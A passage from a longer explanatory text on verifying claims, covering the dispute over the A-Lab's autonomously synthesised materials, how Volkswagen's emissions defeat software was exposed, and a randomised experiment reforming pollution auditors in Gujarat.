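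By their account, the lab had classed 36 products as successes, including two that people had to reheat by hand. The headline figure of 41 also included seven partial successes, in which the target made up less than half the product by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 full successes. Some compounds had several problems, so the counts below overlap.

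| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 | For KMn3O6, the model misses major peaks |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | For MgCuP2O7, the prediction is ordered but the fitted structure is disordered |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and chemists already know a disordered version | 24 | Five lead antimony oxides, reported in disordered form in the 1980s |
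| Other chemists had already reported the compound itself | 3 | MnAgO2 |

The lead antimony oxides belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment with variants that the ancient Egyptians used.

In some cases the evidence against the predicted ordering is strong. An ordered form of Mg3NiO4 should give a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The size of the repeating unit also matches a random three-to-one mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years as catalysts. In other cases the data are inconclusive. A peak at 9.3 degrees would distinguish the predicted form of MgV4Cu3O14 from a known disordered compound, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees.

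Leeman and colleagues accepted that the lab had made three compounds as predicted, though two of the three patterns fitted badly. Other chemists had already reported all three, so they counted no new materials. They argued that the A-Lab's data gave no good evidence of the ordered compounds, not that those compounds are impossible to make.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was worthy of high-level publication, but noted that many of the lab's products had identical patterns. The lab had made variants of one compound by swapping some atoms for others, and the software had treated each new composition as a new compound.

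### The authors' reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Ceder supplied new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. Ceder agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

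In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave a fuller answer in *Author Correction* and in the revised paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They wrote that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. This defence has merit because the A-Lab was partly a test of whether software could work out how to make a compound without a recipe to copy. If the training data contained no recipe for a compound, making it is evidence of that ability, even if someone else had already made it. They applied this standard to their own results and removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data.

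They count a product as a success if it has the target's composition and basic crystal structure, even if its atoms are partly disordered. They point out that databases of calculated compounds list disordered materials as ordered, and that researchers who screen these databases commonly accept this.

They also refined the original patterns again by hand to check whether known compounds other than the target could explain the peaks. For 36 of the 40 remaining successes (not the same 36 that the critics examined), they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. The other four were inconclusive. Expert reviewers assessed this re-analysis for *Nature*. The authors concede that the software may misread mixtures, but say it generally identifies the main component correctly, which is what the lab needs to choose its next experiment.

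The defence of "novel" does not fit the original text, which said that the targets were new to the lab and, separately, that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports to the authors' knowledge. The revised supplement lists earlier reports of the same or related compositions for 44 of the 57 remaining targets. Only four of the targets that the lab made or may have made have no such report. Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for three of these too poor to be evidence of anything. The fourth, CaNi(PO3)4, has a predicted X-ray pattern almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate without calcium. One or more of the four could be new to science, but the X-ray patterns do not establish this.

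The authors have a stronger case that the lab made most of its targets in some form. They considered rival explanations in their re-analysis, which went through expert review, and they lowered their own count. But they did the re-analysis themselves, and the critics' paper could not address it because it was published almost two years earlier.

Much of the gap between the authors' success rate of 63% and the critics' 5% comes from what each side counts as a success. For Ba2ZrSnO6, the critics' fit contained two unreacted ingredients along with a known barium tin oxide and a known disordered form of the target, the last at 21% by weight. The target is present by the authors' standard for structure, but the synthesis failed for a chemist who wanted a new and reasonably pure compound.

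Not every summary of the work reflects the correction. The corrected paper's page in PubMed Central, a US government archive, still has a line crediting the lab with 41 novel compounds.

### What the published patterns could not settle

The critics could test the claims because the lab had made a specific statement about each compound and published the plot it was based on. The supplement also contained the structure files, which showed where the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted. Interpreting this evidence still required the right expertise. The paper had passed peer review before Palgrave objected, and the correction came more than two years after publication.

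The critique independently analysed patterns that the A-Lab had taken, and the A-Lab team's own re-analysis used the same patterns, so neither provided an independent measurement. Unlike a swept floor, though, a powder can be kept and measured again, and the A-Lab makes several grams of each.

Another X-ray scan would not always help. For K2TiCr(PO4)3, the critics could explain the X-ray pattern as a mixture of chromium oxide and a known phosphate that contains no chromium. A chemist could test this by looking for chromium inside the phosphate grains. Measuring the chromium in the whole powder would not be enough, because the powder would contain chromium under either explanation. For metals that X-rays barely distinguish, neutron diffraction can sometimes show how the metals are ordered, as it has in similar phosphates of nickel and zinc.

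Leeman and colleagues cite a preprint in which Yamamoto and colleagues determined the structure of one of the claimed successes, Ba6Na2Ta2V2O17, and found that it differed from the prediction.

Whether a powder is new depends on what other people have made, so measuring it cannot show that it is new. The wrong baseline in the filter example is a similar problem. A verifier has to search the literature, and searching only one database can miss known compounds.

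Comparing the A-Lab's report with its files would not have exposed the problem either, because the software's mistaken readings were in the files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Beyond fabrication* that when their program traces a number in an AI-written paper to the agent's files, the match does not show that the experiment was sound.

The Berkeley group has since written software that presents rival explanations of the data instead of only one. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches combinations of up to five compounds by default, refines the promising ones and lists all those that fit the data well. If a lab believes it has made a single mixed crystal, the program can compare that explanation with a blend of separate known compounds, as the A-Lab's critics had to do by hand. Dara can only consider structures that are in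 its reference databases or that the user supplies. When several explanations fit equally well, a chemist has to choose between them or take a different kind of measurement.

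## Volkswagen's diesel cars: laboratory tests and road tests

The A-Lab's critics could work only from published plots, whereas car emissions regulators can measure a car's exhaust in their own laboratory. Yet between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that let them pass the official test while polluting far more on the road. The discrepancy became known after a small university team drove two of the company's models around California with instruments on board to measure the exhaust.

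### How a car got its certificate

The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm human health and help form smog. Diesel engines produce more NOx than petrol engines, and reducing it can mean more soot or higher fuel use. This is because hot combustion with plenty of oxygen leaves less soot but creates more NOx, and tuning an engine for fuel economy also raises NOx. From the 2007 model year, the United States cut the permitted amount by more than 90% and gave diesels no special allowance. The relevant limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre.

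To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year and each group of similar vehicles. Its application had to include emissions test results and to describe and justify every device that could change how the emission controls worked. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, issued a separate certificate. In a plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen accepted a detailed statement of facts about what it told the two regulators. Its employees had described the emission controls at length but left out the software that the engines needed to pass the tests.

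The test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a schedule that sets its speed for each second. The main American schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour. It imitates a city trip with frequent stops and includes one start with a cold engine and one with a hot engine.

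The schedule is standard and public, so an independent laboratory can repeat the test under the same conditions, as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*. But publication also lets the manufacturer know exactly what the car will have to do.

### Software that recognised the schedule

Contag and colleagues worked out how the cars detected the test by studying the engine control unit, a computer that reads the car's sensors and controls functions such as fuel injection and exhaust treatment. Bosch built the unit and wrote its code, and carmakers adjusted the settings for each model. The researchers examined 926 copies of this software, obtained from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car-tuning enthusiasts, and found a potential defeat device in 406.

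In the versions described, the software assumed that the car was being tested until something ruled this out. When the engine started, the software checked that a few temperatures and the air pressure were within ranges that almost any car would meet. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. For each of several known test schedules, it stored an upper and a lower limit on how far the car should have gone at each moment. For example, if a schedule takes a car six kilometres in the first ten minutes, a car that has covered nine by then can't be following it. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every stored schedule, the software switched to its settings for ordinary driving. Early versions had no stored schedules, a later one had seven, and by 2014 one had ten.

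This method only had to be reliable at recognizing tests. If the software treated a test as a road trip, the car would fail in front of the regulator, whereas treating a road trip as a test merely made the car run cleanly for a while. The software started by assuming that the car was being tested, which made the more serious error unlikely.

Volkswagen benefited in several ways from weakening its cars' emission controls on the road. Some of its cars cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, which the driver or a mechanic had to top up. In its larger diesels, using less of the solution allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. In other cars, the emission controls strained the soot filter. A complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, put the filter's life at 50,000 miles in normal use, although Volkswagen had to meet a standard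 of 120,000.

Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long on the road. They decided to have the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they had the software also check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. A senior supervisor approved this in April 2013, and Volkswagen later installed the change during maintenance of cars already on the road. It told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

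Many people inside the company knew about the software. Engineers objected to it in 2006. According to the agreed facts, the supervisor who heard their objections told those at the meeting to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

A defeat device can be far simpler than this. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture, and emitted more carbon monoxide, whenever the air conditioning was on. Official tests at the time were done with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Contag and colleagues also found a device in a Fiat 500X that relied on a timer.

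### Three cars, five routes and a trip to Seattle

The study that led to Volkswagen's exposure began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit for NOx. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, thought that cars built for the stricter American limit might do better and so show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. In November 2012 it asked for proposals. According to Thiruvengadam's *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga "Dieselgate"*, a team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000.

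The team was able to compare its road results with laboratory results partly by luck. It had planned to work near its campus and in northern Florida, but Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) explain in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the search for suitable cars led them to southern California. There they could use CARB's test laboratory to test the cars on rollers.

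*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) described the work without naming the models. Members of the team later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW from two agencies, got the Passat from a private owner, and found no fault codes in any of them. Volkswagen did not choose the cars, prepare them, take the readings or pay for the study, so the measurement was strictly independent.

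Each car carried a portable instrument that sampled the exhaust, measured the concentration of each gas and recorded the exhaust flow rate. These measurements and the distance driven were used to calculate emissions in grams per kilometre. To check the instrument, the team ran the Passat on CARB's rollers and measured the same exhaust with the laboratory's equipment. Over the official schedule, the portable instrument measured 0.015 grams of NOx per kilometre and the laboratory equipment measured 0.018. A difference this small matters little when checking for emissions ten or twenty times the limit.

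The team planned five routes: a motorway route near Los Angeles, a city route in each of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. It drove most of them at least twice, with different drivers. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre; the limit is 0.043.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official schedule on CARB's rollers | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
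| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens comfortably passed the laboratory test. Thompson and colleagues found that on the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed close to the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

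Some gap would be expected because road driving differs from the official schedule. The cars were heavier than in the official test, the mountain road was steep, and the Jetta did one of its motorway runs in rush hour. Diesel cars also burn off the soot in their filters from time to time, which raises NOx. On three routes, the Jetta's emissions were 19% to 97% higher in the run that included a burn-off. These effects are far too small to explain the results. The engines were also already warm at the start of each road test, which should have lowered emissions compared with the official schedule and its cold start.

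The Los Angeles city route allows an even closer comparison because it follows, with small changes, the streets on which engineers based the official schedule. The Passat emitted about 50 times as much NOx on that route as on the rollers. Hard driving alone does not explain the difference. On a second roller schedule with high speeds and sharp acceleration, the Passat's emissions were about 97% below the limit, although the Jetta's were 58% above it.

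The BMW served as a partial control because it used the same type of exhaust treatment as the Passat. The comparison on the Los Angeles city route favors the BMW, because the team drove it there on a public holiday, when traffic was light. In San Francisco, where traffic was typical for both cars, the Passat emitted about 15 times as much as the BMW.

The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres. Its emissions averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, six times the limit, but fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour. So the car's equipment could clean the exhaust on the road, at least in easy conditions.

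The team did not accuse anyone. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that its settings might be limiting urea use. They took the cars' good results on the rollers as further evidence that the two cars were working as intended. Thiruvengadam later stressed that the university had not found a defeat device and could not have identified one from data on three cars.

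### Why the regulators' own checks had found nothing

*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two checks that American regulators relied on in addition to the certificate. Manufacturers had to test cars again after production, and the EPA tested a few dozen cars a year at its laboratory in Michigan, picking some at random and others because of complaints or odd test data. Neither check indicated a problem with Volkswagen's diesels.

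The manufacturer ran the first check, so its failure is no surprise. The second check's failure is more instructive because the EPA chose the cars, ran the tests and kept the data, and Volkswagen could not alter the readings. It failed because the in-use rules required the standard driving schedules on rollers, and the software detected those schedules whoever ran them. Testing a thousand cars instead of a few dozen would not have exposed the software, and neither would changing who paid the testers.

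The EPA had reason to expect cheating. According to Yacobucci, it had repeatedly found manufacturers using defeat devices since the 1970s, and Volkswagen was one of the first it accused, in 1973. Carder and colleagues note that Volkswagen settled that case for $120,000. In 1998 Honda settled for $267 million and Ford for $7.8 million, in fines and pollution measures. That year the EPA also accused seven makers of engines for trucks and other heavy vehicles, including Cummins, Caterpillar and Volvo. By the time of the West Virginia study, American rules provided for road checks with portable instruments on heavy vehicles but did not require them for cars.

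European regulators relied more on government testing before a car went on sale, and they missed the software too. A predictable test has the same weakness whether a government or a company laboratory runs it.

### From the report to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the university submitted its final report on May 15. Thiruvengadam quotes an internal email in which an official responsible for the company's environmental compliance in the United States wrote, "It should first be decided whether we are honest."

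According to the facts agreed in the plea agreement, Volkswagen's engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators, and supervisors chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees gave CARB false explanations for the gap between laboratory and road emissions, including driving patterns and technical problems. In December, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall and told the regulators that it would fix a software problem responsible for the high emissions.

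CARB, working with the EPA, kept asking more specific questions and ran more tests of its own, but at times it still relied on what the company told it. In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured CARB that the group's larger 3-litre diesels did not have the same problem. CARB approved the new models the next day. That November, Audi admitted that those cars also contained a defeat device.

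The regulators' strongest means of pressure was their power to withhold the certificate for the 2016 models. When they threatened to use it, Volkswagen's supervisors approved a script for an August 19, 2015, meeting with CARB that still concealed the software. One employee departed from the script and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers and on the road. On September 3, almost sixteen months after the university's report, the company formally admitted using a defeat device. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen disclosed that all three generations of the engine had a second set of settings intended to run only during certification tests.

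The public learned of the violations on September 18. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reported that roughly 482,000 cars had emissions of up to 40 times the standard. That count did not include cars with larger engines, whose violations were discovered later. Earlier, while the company was preparing its admission, an in-house lawyer had made remarks that several employees took as advice to destroy evidence. About 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, $2.8 billion of that total was a criminal penalty.

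A study costing about $69,000 started the case but did not settle it. The road measurements let regulators ask a question that Volkswagen could not answer honestly without confessing. Getting that answer took more testing, a threat to a year's sales and one employee who ignored instructions. An overseer with the same measurements but no power to block sales might have kept receiving explanations about driving patterns instead of a confession.

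### Road tests, roadside sensors and fuel meters

A week after the announcement, the EPA told manufacturers it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. Carder and colleagues suggested, among other things, "surprise" driving schedules, which manufacturers could not store in a car's software because they would not know them in advance.

The larger change was to test cars outside the laboratory. The ICCT lists Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States among the places where governments now test emissions in real driving, either when they certify a car or later in its life. Before a car can be approved in Europe, it has to go through a road test with portable instruments like those the West Virginia team used. Traffic, hills and the driver's habits make every trip different, so the car's software has much less to identify a test by. The test still has limits, for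 instance on temperature and altitude, and a manufacturer could in principle set a car to run cleanly only within them.

The European Union now also requires its member states to carry out a minimum number of independent tests each year on cars already approved. A road test at approval would not be enough on its own, because the car a manufacturer presents may differ from those customers drive, and an update can change a car's software years after its sale.

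Roadside remote sensing measures emissions from passing cars without a scheduled test. A device beside the road sends a beam of light through each car's exhaust and measures how much of the light the different gases absorb, while a camera records the number plate. The car carries no equipment and follows no test schedule, so its software has no sign of a test to detect. A single reading covers only a moment, perhaps one of hard acceleration, so it is weak evidence about that particular car, but thousands of readings can show that one model emits far more than another.

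In 2017 the ICCT and the FIA Foundation set up The Real Urban Emissions Initiative (TRUE) to collect independent data on emissions in real traffic. The ICCT used such data to estimate in 2025 that 16 million diesel cars with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe, 11 million of them with extreme emissions. It has also found that some diesels certified to strict modern standards emit two to four times the limit. The ICCT campaigns for cleaner vehicles and commissioned the study that exposed Volkswagen, so it has an interest in the subject, but numbers this large suggest that the gap between laboratory and road emissions went well beyond one company.

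Fuel use is a different problem because it depends heavily on the owner. New cars in the European Union carry a meter that records the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. The meters are especially useful for plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from a socket. A hybrid's official fuel consumption combines laboratory measurements with an assumption about how much of its driving will be electric. If owners charge their cars less often than assumed, the official figure will be too low even if every laboratory measurement is correct. European Commission data from the meters show that actual fuel consumption exceeds the official figure by much more for plug-in hybrids than for ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

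Such a gap can arise without a defeat device, and a road test lasting an hour or two would not reveal it. A tester can start with a full or empty battery, but only records from months of ordinary use show how often people plug in. The meters are independent of the owner but not fully independent of the carmaker, which builds them into the car, and this weakens them as evidence.

### A gap is not proof of a defeat device

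A car may pollute more on the road than in the laboratory for at least three reasons, and road measurements alone do not show which one applies. Its software may recognise the test. Its emission controls may weaken in cold weather or on steep hills, perhaps to protect the engine, without trying to detect a test. The driving may also be harder than anything in the laboratory test. The BMW emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road, yet Yacobucci noted in September 2015 that only Volkswagen had faced an accusation over gaps between laboratory and road results.

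American law defines a defeat device as any device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. It makes exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially includes, protection of the vehicle against damage or accident, starting the engine, and emergency vehicles. The European definition uses much of the same language. It covers any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls operate, and that reduces their effectiveness in normal use.

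A central question in London was how much the word "purpose" should matter. Around 1.6 million owners of diesel cars are suing many manufacturers there. To keep the litigation manageable, the court examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, notes that nobody alleged a device identical to Volkswagen's. The owners said that about seven of the roughly 40 alleged devices detected that the car was being tested. The others included "thermal windows", settings that let the emission controls work best within a certain temperature range.

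The owners argued that the controls must work on the road much as they do in the test, from −15°C to 40°C, with only narrow exceptions. Cockerill thought this would come close to finding a prohibited device in every diesel car of that generation. Some manufacturers argued that the law banned only true cheat devices. Others claimed so much freedom to trade one pollutant against another that, the judge wrote, they had almost given themselves carte blanche as long as a car passed the test.

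The High Court gave judgment in the *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* on July 10, 2026. According to the official summary, a defeat device must sense one or more parameters of the test, including its boundary, and must be intended to make the emission controls work better when it senses a test. It was not enough for the owners to show that the controls worked less well outside the test. Both sides also agreed that cars of that period did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road, so a high road reading was not in itself a breach.

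Using this definition, the court rejected most of the allegations but made adverse findings on a few devices. These included a coolant temperature setting in Mercedes cars, which an update had removed in December 2015, and a way of splitting the fuel injection in some older Peugeot and Citroën models.

In rulings since 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union has read the definition of a defeat device more broadly, focusing on whether a device weakens the emission controls in normal driving. Under this reading, a thermal window can be a defeat device even if the software never identifies a test. The ICCT writes that many of the strategies this court ruled out were common among diesel carmakers before European road tests began. One issue in London was whether British courts should follow the European court's post-Brexit decisions.

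The High Court also considered a wider definition, in case its own was wrong. Under the wider definition, it would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from each of the four manufacturing groups, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Some devices operated only outside normal driving conditions, which the court took to mean conditions that drivers commonly and regularly meet. In other cases, the owners had not proved that the device made the emission controls less effective.

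The owners' evidence fell short on that last point, although they had far more of it than the West Virginia team. Their experts had studied the software, restored the sample cars to their original settings and tested them both in the laboratory and on the road. But the court concluded that analysis of the software without test data would usually be insufficient, and it found the tests difficult to interpret. Many engine settings affect NOx at once, and none of the experts' methods for isolating the effect of one setting was entirely satisfactory. The Volkswagen case would also have depended on arguments about engineering if regulators had not had a confession and investigators had not later recovered internal emails.

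A regulator can avoid much of this argument by setting an emissions limit for road driving. A car that exceeds the limit breaks the rule, whether the cause is software designed to cheat, a cautious engineer or an undersized catalyst. European road tests now work this way for new cars, but owners of older cars still have to prove why their cars polluted.

On October 8, 2026, Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that Cockerill had refused the owners permission to appeal. They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, so the narrow definition may not be final in Britain. The High Court had scheduled another trial for that month to decide the consequences of the breaches it did find.

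## Factory auditors in Gujarat: a randomised experiment

Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests that American regulators ran themselves. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat didn't need to trick the tests, because each factory hired and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and followed both groups for two years. It is the most direct test so far of how an overseer should organise its verifiers.

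### An auditor hired by the plant

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court required the plants with the most potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

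Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the price and could hire a different auditor the next year, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win work, even though the rules looked strict. Each four-person team had to meet technical standards and renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

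Audit prices suggest that many auditors did not take all the required measurements. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old system during the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

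The board's staff thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to make sure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office" (quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

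### What the researchers changed

The sample covered small and medium-sized plants that needed an audit from a private firm, all around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the plant lost its choice of auditor. The researchers assigned one at random, and the plant had to use it.

The plant also stopped paying its auditor. Each auditor instead received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool that the researchers had raised, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a small profit.

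Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that 20% of readings would be checked, but the colleges arrived unannounced. The colleges held a different class of certificate and could not audit these plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for work.

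In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged the differences for water and air separately, and the mean of those two averages was the auditor's score, with zero for a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. However, an auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could still score near zero, because the errors would cancel out.

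Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. Nobody had told the auditors this might happen. The results did not go to the board or affect anyone's pay, so these back-checks were a held-out check.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest results concern suspended particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

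Bunching below a limit can have causes other than false reporting. Cleaning smoke costs money, so a plant might clean it just enough to pass. A regulator under pressure from industry might also set the limit at a level that most plants already meet. In either case, the back-check readings would also have bunched just below the limit, but they did not.

It seems less likely that the auditors measured honestly on unusual days. They arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters or run its boiler at lower power for the day, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. The contractors in the filter example could prepare for an announced inspection in much the same way. But such a plant would probably produce a range of low readings rather than a cluster just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules also announced their visits, and far fewer of their readings fell in the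 band.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so the old system hid good performance as well as bad. An auditor who invents a reading doesn't need to know whether the plant is clean, and a figure slightly below the limit attracts little attention either way.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
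| Back-check particulate readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how far the share of passing readings in audits exceeded the share in back-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The study's main result, a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance, is based on the last row. Pollution varies from day to day, so a mismatch between one audit and one back-check means little, but this variation should not make audit readings lower than back-check readings on average. Under the new rules, auditors still placed far more particulate readings in the narrow band than the back-checks did, so some false reporting continued.

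Comparisons within the same audit firm suggest that the new rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than attracting more honest auditors. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at the other plants they audited. Extra income alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because a firm could have spent it on audits at either kind of plant. Far fewer readings were available for a same-firm comparison of the gap between audits and back-checks. That estimate also points towards more accurate reports under the new rules, but it could be due to chance.

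Only about 70% of the plants in each group submitted audits. The others had closed, disputed that they needed an audit or failed to comply. The new rules did not lead more plants to submit audits.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants, whether or not they had submitted a report. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Readings varied so widely that a difference of this size could be a substantial amount of pollution. For example, biochemical oxygen demand measures water pollution by the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down the waste. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fifth of a standard deviation was more than the legal limit of 30.

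Most of the reduction was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, gives a reduction of 28% for air and water pollutants. In the journal article, the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were real.

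The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly in the dirtiest fifth, and many remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the board's penalties, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up over 70% of the board's actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over.

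The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

Three of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test them separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they would not have enough money to do the measurements.

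The new rules all began together except the accuracy pay, which started at the beginning of the second year. During the first year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell gradually, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When the accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations before falling again. It stayed roughly flat at plants under the old rules. Since auditors' usual error was to report too little pollution, the sudden rise suggests that the pay made them more accurate.

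This evidence is weaker than the rest because every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the accuracy pay at the same time. Attributing changes in their reports to the pay assumes that nothing else affecting those reports changed at the new year, but at least two other things did. The researchers reassigned auditors to plants, and they showed each auditor how the formula would have scored its first-year readings. An auditor who had just learned that someone was calculating its errors might have become more careful even without a bonus. There were also no back-checks under the old rules in the first year, so the researchers had to compare reported pollution over time instead of errors.

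Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks may have had an effect of their own. During the held-out round, audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if a college had recently back-checked one of their clients in that group. They had apparently realised that they could be caught at those plants too.

### When the regulator does not act

An honest report gives a plant a reason to clean up only if the plant expects someone to act on it. At the same time, the same economists ran a second experiment with the board on government inspections, where the plant neither chooses nor pays the inspector. They doubled the inspection rate at half of 960 plants and assigned the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

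According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the extra inspections raised the share of readings within the limit by less than 4 percentage points, from 61%, and the statistical evidence for even that was weak. Officials did not know which reports came from plants in the experiment and responded in much the same way to similar findings in both groups, so they had not given the extra inspections less weight.

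The economists' explanation is that random visits mostly reached plants the board would not have punished. When the board could have inspected a plant again, warned it or ordered it to close, it took no further action about 83% of the time. Even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit, the board took no further action roughly 70% of the time.

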